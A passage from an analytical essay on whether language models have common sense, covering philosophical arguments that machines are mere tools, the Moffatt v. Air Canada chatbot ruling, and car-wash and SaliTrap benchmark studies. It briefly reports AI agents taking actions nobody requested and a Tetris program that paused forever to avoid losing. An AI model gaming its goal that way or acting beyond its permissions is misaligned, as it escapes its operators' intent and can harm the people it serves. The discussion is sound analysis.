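Defenders also cite the record of earlier predictions. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 failed, and that GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander argues that such failures are therefore weak evidence that the approach is a dead end. The record shows that Marcus was wrong to treat those failures as signs of a limit, but it does not refute his and Davis's complaint that new failures keep replacing the old ones.

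### When slips count against the ability

Everyone makes mistakes, so the dispute is about which mistakes matter. Cappelen and Dever consider three ways a model might fall short: failing too often, giving answers that are too absurd, or failing at things that are too easy. A person who gets the sum of 3,477 and 2,508 slightly wrong can probably add, but a person who thinks that one and one make three may not be able to. Cappelen and Dever doubt that any of these failures shows the absence of a mind. They suggest that conditions that are normal for people may be abnormal for a language model, and could mislead it much as a hollow mask fools human eyes that otherwise work well.

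That may be right about minds, but it is little help to people who rely on chatbots, because they use them in conditions that are normal for people. If an everyday errand is an abnormal condition for a model, the model still lacks some of the common sense its users expect.

Cappelen and Dever give a more useful example, a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but never biometric ones, his partners should describe his skill more narrowly and choose safes with locks he can open. If he fails occasionally for no clear reason, they may do better to say that he can open safes but is unreliable. More generally, failures are a reason to describe an ability more narrowly if they are systematic, and otherwise mostly show that it is less reliable.

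Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's results suggest that models' failures are partly systematic. A typical scenario has three to five criteria. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of criteria on average, so if it had missed them at random, it would have passed about 28% of scenarios with four criteria. It passed 48.3% of all scenarios, so its misses were concentrated in some of them, perhaps partly because one mistake led to another. But when Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs from all the models, they also found recurring patterns. Models often acted on what they saw first, without checking the calendar or the settings for facts that would have changed the right action, even though they had the tools to find them. More thinking time added only about 1.5 percentage points for two models and nothing for the others. These models seem to have a great deal of everyday knowledge, but they are weaker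 at noticing when a request calls for more of it than the user mentioned.

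## The argument that machines without common sense can only be tools

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a lack of common sense affects how well a machine performs and also means it can only be a tool. In their view, people supply such a machine's purposes and are responsible for what it does. In this debate, an agent is instead something that acts on its own understanding of what matters. The agents that engineers build, such as those in TheAgentCompany, could still be tools by this definition.

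The argument has four steps:

1. To be more than a tool, a thing must be able to judge what matters in situations that nobody specified in advance.
2. Judging what matters in such situations takes common sense.
3. Machines lack common sense.
4. Machines are therefore only tools, and their purposes and the responsibility for what they do stay with people.

The third step can mean that machines don't yet have common sense or that they cannot have it. If they just don't have it yet, the conclusion is temporary, because a better machine could become more than a tool. The argument also works only if "common sense" means the same thing in the second and third steps. A model might have the everyday knowledge that benchmarks measure and still be unable to judge what matters, or it might be able to judge what matters without having that knowledge.

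### A rule about trust

Brachman and Levesque think that machines do not yet have common sense, and their rule against deploying autonomous systems without it is a practical version of the argument. In *Machines like Us*, they imagine a self-driving car that drives better than its owner and goes alone to collect the groceries. It comes to a traffic light stuck on red and waits indefinitely. It can avoid obstacles, keep to its lane and plan a route, but none of these skills helps. A human driver would soon realize that the light was broken and find a way around the problem.

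In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI*, Brachman repeats another of Levesque's examples, in which a squirrel comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. A driver has probably never seen this before and probably never will again, but knows at once that it is harmless and keeps driving. Unlike the broken light, the squirrel gives the driver no reason to depart from the routine. A simple rule, such as stopping whenever something unfamiliar appears, would therefore fail in one of the two cases. Brachman concludes that people should not leave a system unchecked if it could do any harm.

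Brachman and Levesque also want autonomous systems to take advice, as McCarthy intended his Advice Taker to do. A passenger should be able to tell the car that the light is broken. In the Institute for Experiential AI's interview *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Brachman says a system would have to isolate the belief that the advice concerns, and that it is hard to see how current neural networks could do this. A chatbot can use advice during a conversation, but the conversation does not normally change the model's parameters, so a correction from one customer does not help the next.

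Brachman sees no fundamental obstacle to machine common sense and finds nothing "magic or ineffable" about commonsense reasoning. He expects today's networks to need additions from older kinds of AI, although he can imagine a network achieving common sense without them.

This version of the argument is about how people should use machines, and it requires no view on whether machines have minds. An operator can apply it by degrees, for example by letting a chatbot look up bookings but having an employee approve refunds. The difficulty is deciding when a system has enough common sense to do more. Brachman and Levesque offer no threshold and acknowledge that nobody has yet defined common sense adequately.

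### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, where Marvin Minsky, the head of its AI laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine commonsense knowledge. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that the real problem was how a program could identify which facts were relevant in a given situation, rather than how to store them. Bar-Hillel raised the same objection to McCarthy.

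Minsky's solution was to organize facts into frames. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists the facts normally relevant to it. Dreyfus thought frames raised the same problem again. Before a program can use the birthday frame, it has to recognize that it is at a birthday party. To do that, it has to know which features of the scene are relevant, so it needs another frame, then a further frame to choose that one, and so on without end. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach.

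Drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because some things already stand out to them, depending on their needs, their interests and what their bodies can do. They do not start with neutral facts and then work out which ones matter. A person leaving a room usually just goes out, without looking at the door, recalling what doors are for and inferring that this one will open. Experience makes these responses more precise, and someone who has learned to find their way around a city sees it differently from a newcomer. Dreyfus thought that human intelligence rests on this everyday coping, much of which people share with animals.

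Dreyfus was just as critical of researchers who tried to avoid Minsky's mistake. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept consulting their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. He called this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a fixed set of features, much as ants do. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote a program called Pengi to play a computer game in which the player and penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented things by their role in the action, so a block close to the player could trigger a kick. But its programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant. Neither approach explained how a system could learn that something new had become important.

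Dreyfus argued against particular methods and did not claim to have proved that no machine could ever have common sense. He thought Walter Freeman's work on the dynamics of the brain offered a new basis for understanding human intelligence. A language model uses none of the methods Dreyfus criticized, because nobody gives it frames or decides in advance which facts it may need.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that practical advances have made some classic sceptical arguments obsolete, at least in some cases, and that the debate over Dreyfus needs updating. They accept that a few million facts were not enough for common sense, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, often produced text that seemed to show it. They say that language models know, in a pragmatic sense, which facts are relevant in many situations, though not all.

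Durt and colleagues still deny that models understand anything. They think the earlier mistake was to assume that humanlike behaviour requires a humanlike mind, because anyone who assumes this now has to credit a model with understanding whenever it writes well. They explain the models' success by the way people use language. Much of the meaning of words lies in common patterns of use, and a program that has learned those patterns can rearrange them into new text that makes sense to readers, who also fill in missing context. When the researchers asked GPT-3 a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, it answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. GPT-3 had not lived through a pandemic, but it had learned from text by people who wrote about such feelings.

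Dreyfus may have been right about how people recognize what is relevant, but language models can often produce the same result in another way. His account therefore cannot establish on its own that machines lack common sense. Whether machines lack it depends on how they perform, and language models' failures on seemingly easy questions suggest that they recognize relevance unreliably.

### Knowing when to stop making the omelette

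The second step of the argument connects common sense with judging what matters. Hasselberger and Lott (2023) defend this connection most fully in *Where lies the grail*. They think AI researchers too often treat common sense as an informal science of everyday physics and psychology that helps people predict what will happen. Their counterexample is a man who refuses to leave his burning house, even with the fire alarm sounding, until he has finished making an omelette. He may understand perfectly well what fire does, but he fails to recognize that the omelette no longer matters.

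Hasselberger and Lott distinguish two ways of acting intelligently. Efficient task-completion means reaching the result that defines success in an activity, such as checkmate in chess. Intelligent engagement means deciding when, where, how and why to do the activity, given everything else that is happening. A chess player who engages intelligently will play gently when teaching a child and will abandon the game if the building catches fire. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person, would keep playing while the fire destroyed its servers.

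The man with the omelette has to see that his task is no longer worth doing. This differs from the problem of the broken traffic light, where the errand was still worth completing but the car had to find an unusual way to do it.

To judge this, people rely on a sense of their lives as a whole. A dinner guest who says "I'm teaching kindergarten" is describing a continuing project, not what she is doing at that moment. She has many other projects, such as raising a child or saving for retirement, and whatever she does next takes time she could have spent on one of them. Some of her goals are also vague at first. Nobody can say exactly what would make a party good before planning it, so hosting one intelligently includes working out what "good" means. Hasselberger and Lott conclude that common sense is an everyday form of practical wisdom, which includes knowing which goals are worth pursuing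 as well as how to reach them.

In an earlier essay, The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense*, Hasselberger uses the coffee mug on his desk to show how quickly the relevant facts can change. He knows countless things about the mug, including that it cannot be used for baseball and played no part in the French Revolution. When a gust of wind ruffles his papers, the only fact that matters is that the mug is heavy enough to hold them down. He notices this without considering whether to use the crumbs on the table instead. Hasselberger agrees with the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Haugeland thought that understanding requires caring about things, including one's own existence.

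This argument does not show that machines cannot have common sense, and Hasselberger and Lott take no position on whether anyone could build one that does. They do not require such a machine to work like a human brain, and they leave open whether it would need emotions or consciousness. Their criticism of existing systems is mainly about programs that do one kind of task, such as AlphaZero. Chatbots are a harder case for them, since almost any chatbot would tell the man to leave the house if he mentioned the fire. A more revealing test would be whether an assistant reading him the recipe stopped reading when its microphone picked up the alarm.

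Most tests of common sense do not measure this kind of judgement. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's earbuds scenario, the model had to discover facts that the user left out, but it never had to decide whether listening to the podcast was a good idea. If common sense means what Hasselberger and Lott say it means, the second step of the argument is nearly true by definition, but the third is harder to establish, because overlooking everyday facts is only indirect evidence that a model cannot judge what is worth doing.

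### Whose tasks they are

The most direct statement that language models are tools is *LLMs don’t know anything*, a 2024 letter to a scientific journal by Goddu, Noë and Thompson. It responds to two researchers, Yildirim and Paul, who had suggested that models have "instrumental knowledge" and might also have knowledge of the world like that of people. Goddu and colleagues answer that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, because neither has tasks of its own. They think the same is true of a language model, which only performs people's tasks, and that its answers are true or relevant only by the standards of the people who use it.

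They also argue that a system cannot learn about causes from prediction alone. Suppose someone sees coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. After red, the person can correctly predict green without knowing that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or what would make them stop. According to Goddu and colleagues, people learn about causes by acting and seeing what changes, and they act because they need and want things. Psychologists usually use the term "instrumental knowledge" for what people and other animals learn this way.

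The argument about prediction is weaker against models that can act. A model that changes a program, runs it and finds that an error has disappeared has evidence about what caused the error. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the programmer wanted working code and the model wanted nothing. That may be correct, but it has little to do with common sense. If having no needs makes something a tool, a machine with no needs is a tool even if it has excellent common sense, and the conclusion follows without the argument's first three steps.

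### Whether function is enough

*The Myth of Thinking Machines*, an exchange between Luka Zurkic and Andreas Matthias on the website Daily Philosophy, examines how much having a body and needs contributes to common sense. Zurkic sides with Goddu and colleagues. He argues that AI depends on people's instructions because it has no needs that would prompt it to act.

Matthias replies that a model can do what matters in practice without a body. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how it would feel to paint his bedroom walls bright red, and how this might affect his sleep. Copilot answered that the room could feel warm and vibrant, but that red is stimulating and might make it harder to fall asleep. It suggested red pillows or a throw blanket instead. Matthias takes this to show that a model can gain a working understanding of bodies from what people have written about living in one. He concedes that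 the understanding is not genuine, but he thinks a simulation that stands up to examination is as good for all practical purposes.

Someone who wants advice about a bedroom has little reason to care whether Copilot sleeps. But Matthias asked about sleep directly, and people have written a great deal about how colours affect it. His example does not show whether Copilot would have mentioned sleep if he had asked only which shade of red to buy. The condition that the simulation must stand up to examination also matters, because the sceptics' evidence is mostly cases where it did not.

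Matthias's answer about instructions is stronger. Soldiers, police officers and most employees also act on other people's instructions, often without any need of their own to do so, so depending on instructions cannot be enough to make something a tool. A defender of the tool view can reply that a soldier is able to refuse an order, and that courts sometimes punish soldiers for obeying criminal ones. The choice matters to the soldier because either option could ruin their life. If this is the difference between soldiers and machines, it again comes from having something at stake, not from common sense.

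A machine that is only a tool may still be unsafe because, as Matthias also points out, obedience can be dangerous. He thinks that if robots become a threat, it will probably be because they carry out some dictator's will without question.

Further testing is unlikely to settle the disagreement about function. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these models' abilities to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Even if Matthias and Zurkic agreed about every answer Copilot gives, they could still disagree about whether it understands any of them.

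### Infants and animals

The first step of the argument is the hardest to defend, because something can lack common sense and still be more than a tool. Infants and dogs lack the common sense that people expect of adults, but neither are tools. A farmer may use a dog to herd sheep, but the dog would still get hungry and frightened if the farmer had no sheep. Some adults also have very little common sense, and nobody regards them as tools.

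One reply is that animals do have a simpler kind of common sense. A dog can judge what matters to a dog, and people share Dreyfus's everyday coping with animals. This defends the first step by changing what "common sense" means. Evidence that a chatbot lacks an adult's common sense would then not be enough for the third step, because the chatbot would have to lack the dog's kind as well. It probably does, but the reason would be that it has no hunger or fear, and its wrong answers to questions about car washes would be irrelevant.

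Another reply is that infants and animals are not tools because they have needs. Goddu and colleagues could say this, since they connect knowledge with the needs of living things. An infant has needs long before it can make sensible judgements about them. This reply is more convincing, but accepting it means giving up the first step, because needs rather than judgement would then decide what counts as a tool.

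The argument therefore combines two separate questions. One is whether something is a tool, which seems to depend on whether anything matters to it. The other is how much people should let it do unsupervised, which depends on its common sense. A baby is not a tool, even though it lacks the common sense to drive. A machine might have enough common sense to drive anywhere and still be a tool if nothing matters to it. The objection about infants and animals does not apply to Brachman and Levesque's rule, because the rule concerns only supervision.

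### When a tool does something nobody requested

In *An Agent or a Tool* (2025), Holtgrave defends the tool view without relying on common sense or needs. He grants that people can describe an AI system as some kind of agent, but asks whether that description explains anything when a human agent is also involved.

Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. Simple commands work, but complicated ones produce surprising results. With practice, the painter learns how to phrase the commands and what to expect from them. A visitor watching the robot concludes that it made the painting, but to the painter, using the robot is like using a brush. Holtgrave thinks the visitor sees a second agent only because the visitor lacks the painter's practical knowledge. Similarly, when people burn their hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the accident happens because they misunderstood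 what a toaster is for, not because the toaster intended it.

Holtgrave takes from Heidegger the idea that something is a tool because of its place among other tools and uses. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for connecting boards, and boards are for making walls. An AI system that helps with diagnoses has a similar place, since doctors use diagnoses to choose treatments. What happens inside the system makes no difference to whether it is a tool. Photographers use cameras well without knowing all the physics, and a person who throws dice can intend a random result. He therefore does not think that a system's complexity or unpredictability makes it an agent.

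He admits that something can be both a tool and an agent, like a labourer on a building site. If the construction fails, he says, it would be implausible to blame the employer's lack of practical knowledge about the labourer. Yet when an AI system does something its user did not intend, he attributes any appearance of agency to the user's ignorance. He needs a reason to treat the two cases differently, and the obvious one is that the labourer is already an agent in a stronger sense. But without an independent way to tell whether a machine is also an agent in that sense, none of its behaviour could count as evidence against the tool view, because every surprise would be evidence of the user's ignorance.

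In 2026, AI agents took actions that nobody requested. Holtgrave's account implies that their operators did not know how to use them properly, which may be true but does not help predict what the agents will do next.

Hasselberger and Lott's distinction explains more. They mention a program meant to master the video game Tetris that instead learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Nobody had asked it to pause, but it needed no purposes of its own to do so, because pausing satisfied the goal its developers had set. It completed the task without any grasp of why people play games. An unrequested action is therefore not enough to show that a system is an agent in the philosophical sense. A system with broad permissions and a narrow goal could do far more harm in much the same way.

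To predict that harm, engineers have to know what the system's training rewarded, what goal it has been given and what its permissions allow. They may also find it useful to describe the system as trying to achieve something, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. They can do so and still call the system a tool, but that word could mislead operators if it makes them expect something like a hammer, which does nothing until somebody picks it up.

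### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The last part of the argument is that people remain responsible. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal reached this result without deciding what kind of thing a chatbot is.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. Rivers (2024) decided the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the bereavement fare and what Moffatt had paid.

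Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, quotes Rivers's rejection of this argument. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot, though interactive, was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for the information on its website.

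Lerners, a law firm, sets out the test for negligent misrepresentation that Rivers applied. Under this test, Air Canada was liable because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him untrue or misleading information through its chatbot, and he lost money by relying on it. The test does not require the chatbot to have understood bereavement or had purposes of its own.

The result would probably have been the same if an employee had given Moffatt the wrong information. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work, even though employees are agents in every philosophical sense. An operator could likewise be liable for the mistakes of a chatbot that was much more than a tool, so an operator's liability does not show that its chatbot is only a tool.

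The case also shows that it is too vague to say "people" are responsible. Moffatt was using the chatbot, so if responsibility for a tool always lay with whoever was using it, he would have had to bear the loss himself. Rivers instead held the company that offered the chatbot to the public responsible. The tool argument does not specify how to divide responsibility among a model's developer, the operator and the user.

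Being legally responsible for an automated system is also different from controlling it. Hasselberger warns in The New Atlantis that people lose knowledge and control when they let such systems act in their place. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, but that does not mean anyone at the airline considered his situation before the chatbot advised him.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Bridges (2024), in *Air Canada’s Chatbot case*, compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court and notes that the disputed refund was less than $2,000. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, considers it an incremental development of earlier law on people's liability for pre-programmed automated tools. Moffatt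 used the chatbot in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Reasonable care is harder to define for an operator whose system can take actions nobody foresaw than for an airline that can check what its website tells customers about fares.

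## Why models fail questions that seem easy

A chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash might not know that the car has to be there, or it might know this and fail to use it. Researchers can test which is true by rewording the question without adding facts. If the model then answers correctly, it already had the knowledge. For the car wash question, most evidence suggests that models have the knowledge but do not apply it. The evidence is less clear for other questions that seem easy.

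A model can fall short on common sense because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use what it knows, and the remedy depends on which. A developer has to train a model to know something new, but an operator may be able to get it to use what it already knows by changing the system prompt.

### The car wash test

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the car wash question to a Mastodon post from February 2026. The poster had asked four chat assistants, and all of them recommended walking. Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single interface, then tried the question on 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports the results. Opper used no system prompt and told each model that the user wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. The model had to choose between walking and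 driving and give its reasoning.

On a single run, 11 models chose driving and 42 chose walking. The wrong answers gave much the same reasons: the distance was short, and walking would save fuel and be better for the environment. Opper then ran the question ten more times on every model, and most of the 11 did not get it right every time:

| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models |
|---|---|
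| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The five reliable models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. A model's general ability did not fully predict its success, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times while the lighter and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

The repeated runs also showed that some correct answers had been lucky. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar had chosen driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It made the same argument in the next ten runs but chose walking every time.

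Some of the wrong answers connected the car with the car wash. In Opper's raw data, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that walking would let the user "easily transport your car to the wash". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic car wash, but still recommended walking.

Rapidata, a company that collects answers from the public, put the same question and the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. By his table, 46 of the 53 models did worse than this over ten runs, although he also gives the number as 48. The percentages are not quite comparable, because 71.5% is the share of people who were right on one attempt, while GPT-5's 70% is the share of ten attempts that one model got right. Wunderlich says the people had two buttons and no time to think, so some may have answered before they had taken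 in the question.

Opper has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for adding context to prompts, and Wunderlich recommends adding context as one way to prevent such failures. But Opper published the data from every run, and anyone can repeat the test. The greater limitation is that the test consists of one question, so it cannot show how often models fail at other everyday questions.

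### Later retests

Newer models often but not always answer correctly. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of four models, reports that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 recommended driving, while GPT-5.5 recommended walking to save fuel.

*The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, reports 51 runs from May 2026, mostly in the apps that ordinary users have. The prompt mentioned a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away but didn't state that the user wanted to wash the car. Eleven runs produced a clean, correct answer, and 21 failed outright. The rest were correct or nearly so, but with unnecessary or muddled explanation.

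OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with reasoning mode off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. With reasoning off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word. From this, chorrocks concludes that the app was sending all four down one shared path. If so, these were not four independent failures. GPT-5.2 also passed with reasoning off in Microsoft Copilot, where the prompt included an instruction to ignore outside material and use only its own reasoning. The instruction contained no facts about cars.

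Some newer models did worse than older ones. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave no correct answer in any of its three modes, although the model it replaced had been right in two of three. Since chorrocks generally ran each setting once, some of these differences could be due to chance.

A model can do well on many reasoning questions and still fail one that seems easy. In *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026), GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting answered 93 of 94 reasoning questions correctly, missing only a question about a car wash.

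Correct answers to this question have also become harder to interpret. The question spread widely online, so newer models may have seen it and its answer in training. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May after an update, and chorrocks could not tell whether the developers had targeted this question in particular. Better evidence has to come from new questions of the same kind, or from changing the prompt for a model that still fails.

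### Changing the prompt

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, independent researcher Heejin Jo (2026) describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of six sets of instructions. The car wash was 100 metres away. With no instructions, the model never gave the correct answer, which was to drive. Telling it to act as an expert adviser did not help.

Jo then told the model that the user was at home and that her car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was in the driveway. These facts were enough to answer correctly, but the model did so in only 30% of trials.

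The model scored 85% when it was told to work through the situation, task, action and result but was not given the facts about the user. This structure, known as STAR, comes from job interview advice and does not mention cars. Adding those facts raised the score to 95%, and adding more background material raised it to 100%.

The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 successful trials with the structure alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model had written that the car had to get to the car wash, driving was the natural continuation.

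After each wrong answer, Jo also asked how the car would get washed if the user was walking. With no other instructions, Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question is a strong hint, as Jo acknowledges, but the model still had to supply the fact that the car must be at the car wash to be washed.

A model can fail a question every time and still have the knowledge to answer it. Sonnet 4.5 failed all ten of Opper's runs, but Jo's results are good evidence that it had the knowledge all along. Wunderlich writes that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never found it, but it was accessible to at least this one.

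The improvement did not carry over to a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) repeats the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the STAR instructions alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials of a final check. Jo then placed the same four steps inside a system prompt of more than 60 lines, used by the interview coaching app InterviewMate. The score fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

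Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the response began by recommending walking, then went through the four steps, which established that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

But the prompts differed in more than length. The app told the model to play a job candidate and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Jo did not test prompts of intermediate length or move the four steps to another position, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of conflicting instructions. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the structure and how much from a better model. Jo withdraws an earlier suggestion that the first experiment showed the app's own prompt was well designed.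 An operator who tests an instruction on its own can't assume it will work in the finished product.

### How a short distance outweighs the goal

Li and colleagues examined the failure more closely in seven open-weight models. The parameters of such models are public, so researchers can run a model and read the exact probability it assigns to each possible next word before it generates one.

Li and colleagues gave each model a question about walking or driving, added a label for the final answer, and compared the probabilities of the two words that could follow:

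score = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive", known as the log-odds. A score of zero means the two words are equally likely, a positive score favours walking, and a negative one favours driving. Qwen3.5-27B had an average score of +2.2 on the car wash question, which corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of walking (e^2.2 ≈ 9). If the model could output only those two words, it would output "walk" about 90% of the time.

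When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The right answer to the car wash question is to drive at every distance. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances, where a person should walk if the shop is close and drive if it is far.

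If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car wash score should stay below zero at every distance. Li and colleagues instead found that the two sets of scores fell in much the same way as distance grew, with the car wash scores lower by a roughly constant amount that averaged between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. The goal of washing the car shifted each model toward driving but did not by itself determine the answer.

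The invented numbers below show how this can happen. Here the goal of washing the car always lowers the score by 3:

| Distance | Score for the coffee shop | Score for the car wash | Advice about the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | +5 | +2 | Walk |
| 500 m | +4 | +1 | Walk |
| 2 km | +1 | −2 | Drive |
| 10 km | −3 | −6 | Drive |

At 50 metres, the goal reduces the odds in favour of walking from about 148 to 1 to about 7 to 1, which is a large change, but the model still recommends walking. If another model started with a score of only +1 for the coffee shop at 50 metres, the same reduction would take it to −2, and it would recommend driving. It would seem to understand the problem better, although the goal had affected both models equally.

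The real models behaved similarly. The six that failed began to favour driving to the car wash only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving at every distance because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, so a reduction of about 2.5 was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash.

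These results fit the view that models have the relevant knowledge but give it too little weight, since a model that treated washing a car and buying coffee the same way would have shown no shift. But only the car wash question mentions a car, and that word alone might make "drive" more likely, even if the model doesn't recognize that the car has to be at the car wash.

The car wash score can also reasonably fall as the distance gets shorter. The car has to be at the car wash however far away it is, but a distance of 10 kilometres is a second reason to drive, so a sensible adviser could be slightly more certain then than at 50 metres. The mistake is to favour walking at short distances.

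The scores also measure what a model would answer immediately, before it writes out any reasoning. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the seven models to pass, recommended driving in just one of Opper's ten runs.

### Right answers without the right reason

A model that always recommends driving will pass the car wash test. To find out whether a model's answer depends on the goal, a researcher also has to ask a question where walking is the right answer, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card.

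Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ by a small edit that removes an unstated constraint. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, means the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five people agreed on the right choice in each version and the edit reversed that choice.

All ten models that Li and colleagues tested applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed constraints that were present. Claude Opus 4.6 was right almost every time when the constraint applied, but it also acted as if the constraint applied in 18% of cases where it did not. GPT-5.4 made this mistake in 31% of such cases, and the people who checked the questions made it in about 10%. The comparison favors the people, though, because their answers were used to decide which questions to keep.

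A test made up only of questions like the original car wash one rewards caution as much as understanding, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model understands. Caution can also produce answers that lack common sense, such as advice about hiring a van for a user who has bought a lamp.

The models still did worst on questions where an object must be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. The failure extends beyond the question that became famous. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving in only 46% of cases on average.

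In a broader set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues also varied the strength of the surface cue, the detail that points to the wrong answer. For example, a car wash might be 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with strong cues, 76.1% with medium ones and 84.3% with weak ones. The constraint was the same each time, so the models still knew it but used that knowledge less often when the cue was strong.

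Results on the pairs also suggest that simple prompts may not fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, telling them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt clearly made a model better at telling the paired questions apart, and the gain was small. When GPT-5.4 was told to list the necessary conditions, it missed real constraints about as often as before, but it applied constraints that weren't there about 5 percentage points more often.

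This makes Jo's results harder to interpret, though it does not contradict them. Jo used only a question where driving was right, so the 85% does not show whether Sonnet 4.5 would also have recommended walking to buy a gift card. The tasks it wrote down suggest it had recognized why the car mattered. Questions where the car did not matter would have tested this directly.

Automatic grading can have a similar bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers after telling it which constraint each pair was about. In cases where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response it was grading, it made no such mistakes.

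### Tasks that cannot work

A larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026), uses the term "salience bias" for a model's tendency to follow prominent but irrelevant details and overlook what a task requires. Its test, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items. Each is a request for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater, and includes numbers that invite calculation. A model passes if it identifies the problem and doesn't supply a plan that ignores it.

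Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. Software rewrote items that a strong model handled too easily, and the final set favoured items that made it fail. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Comparing items within the test is more informative, and it shows that models did worse when items contained more irrelevant figures.

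Models sometimes pointed out the problem and then helped anyway, which may also make them easier to manipulate. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of items and avoided the trap on 27.1%. Wu and colleagues also report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap, but that figure excludes cases where it recognized the trap and refused.

Wu and colleagues then asked four of the models about the relevant fact in each of these cases, without the original task. More than 90% of the answers identified the problem. They conclude that the models had the knowledge and that the original task suppressed it.

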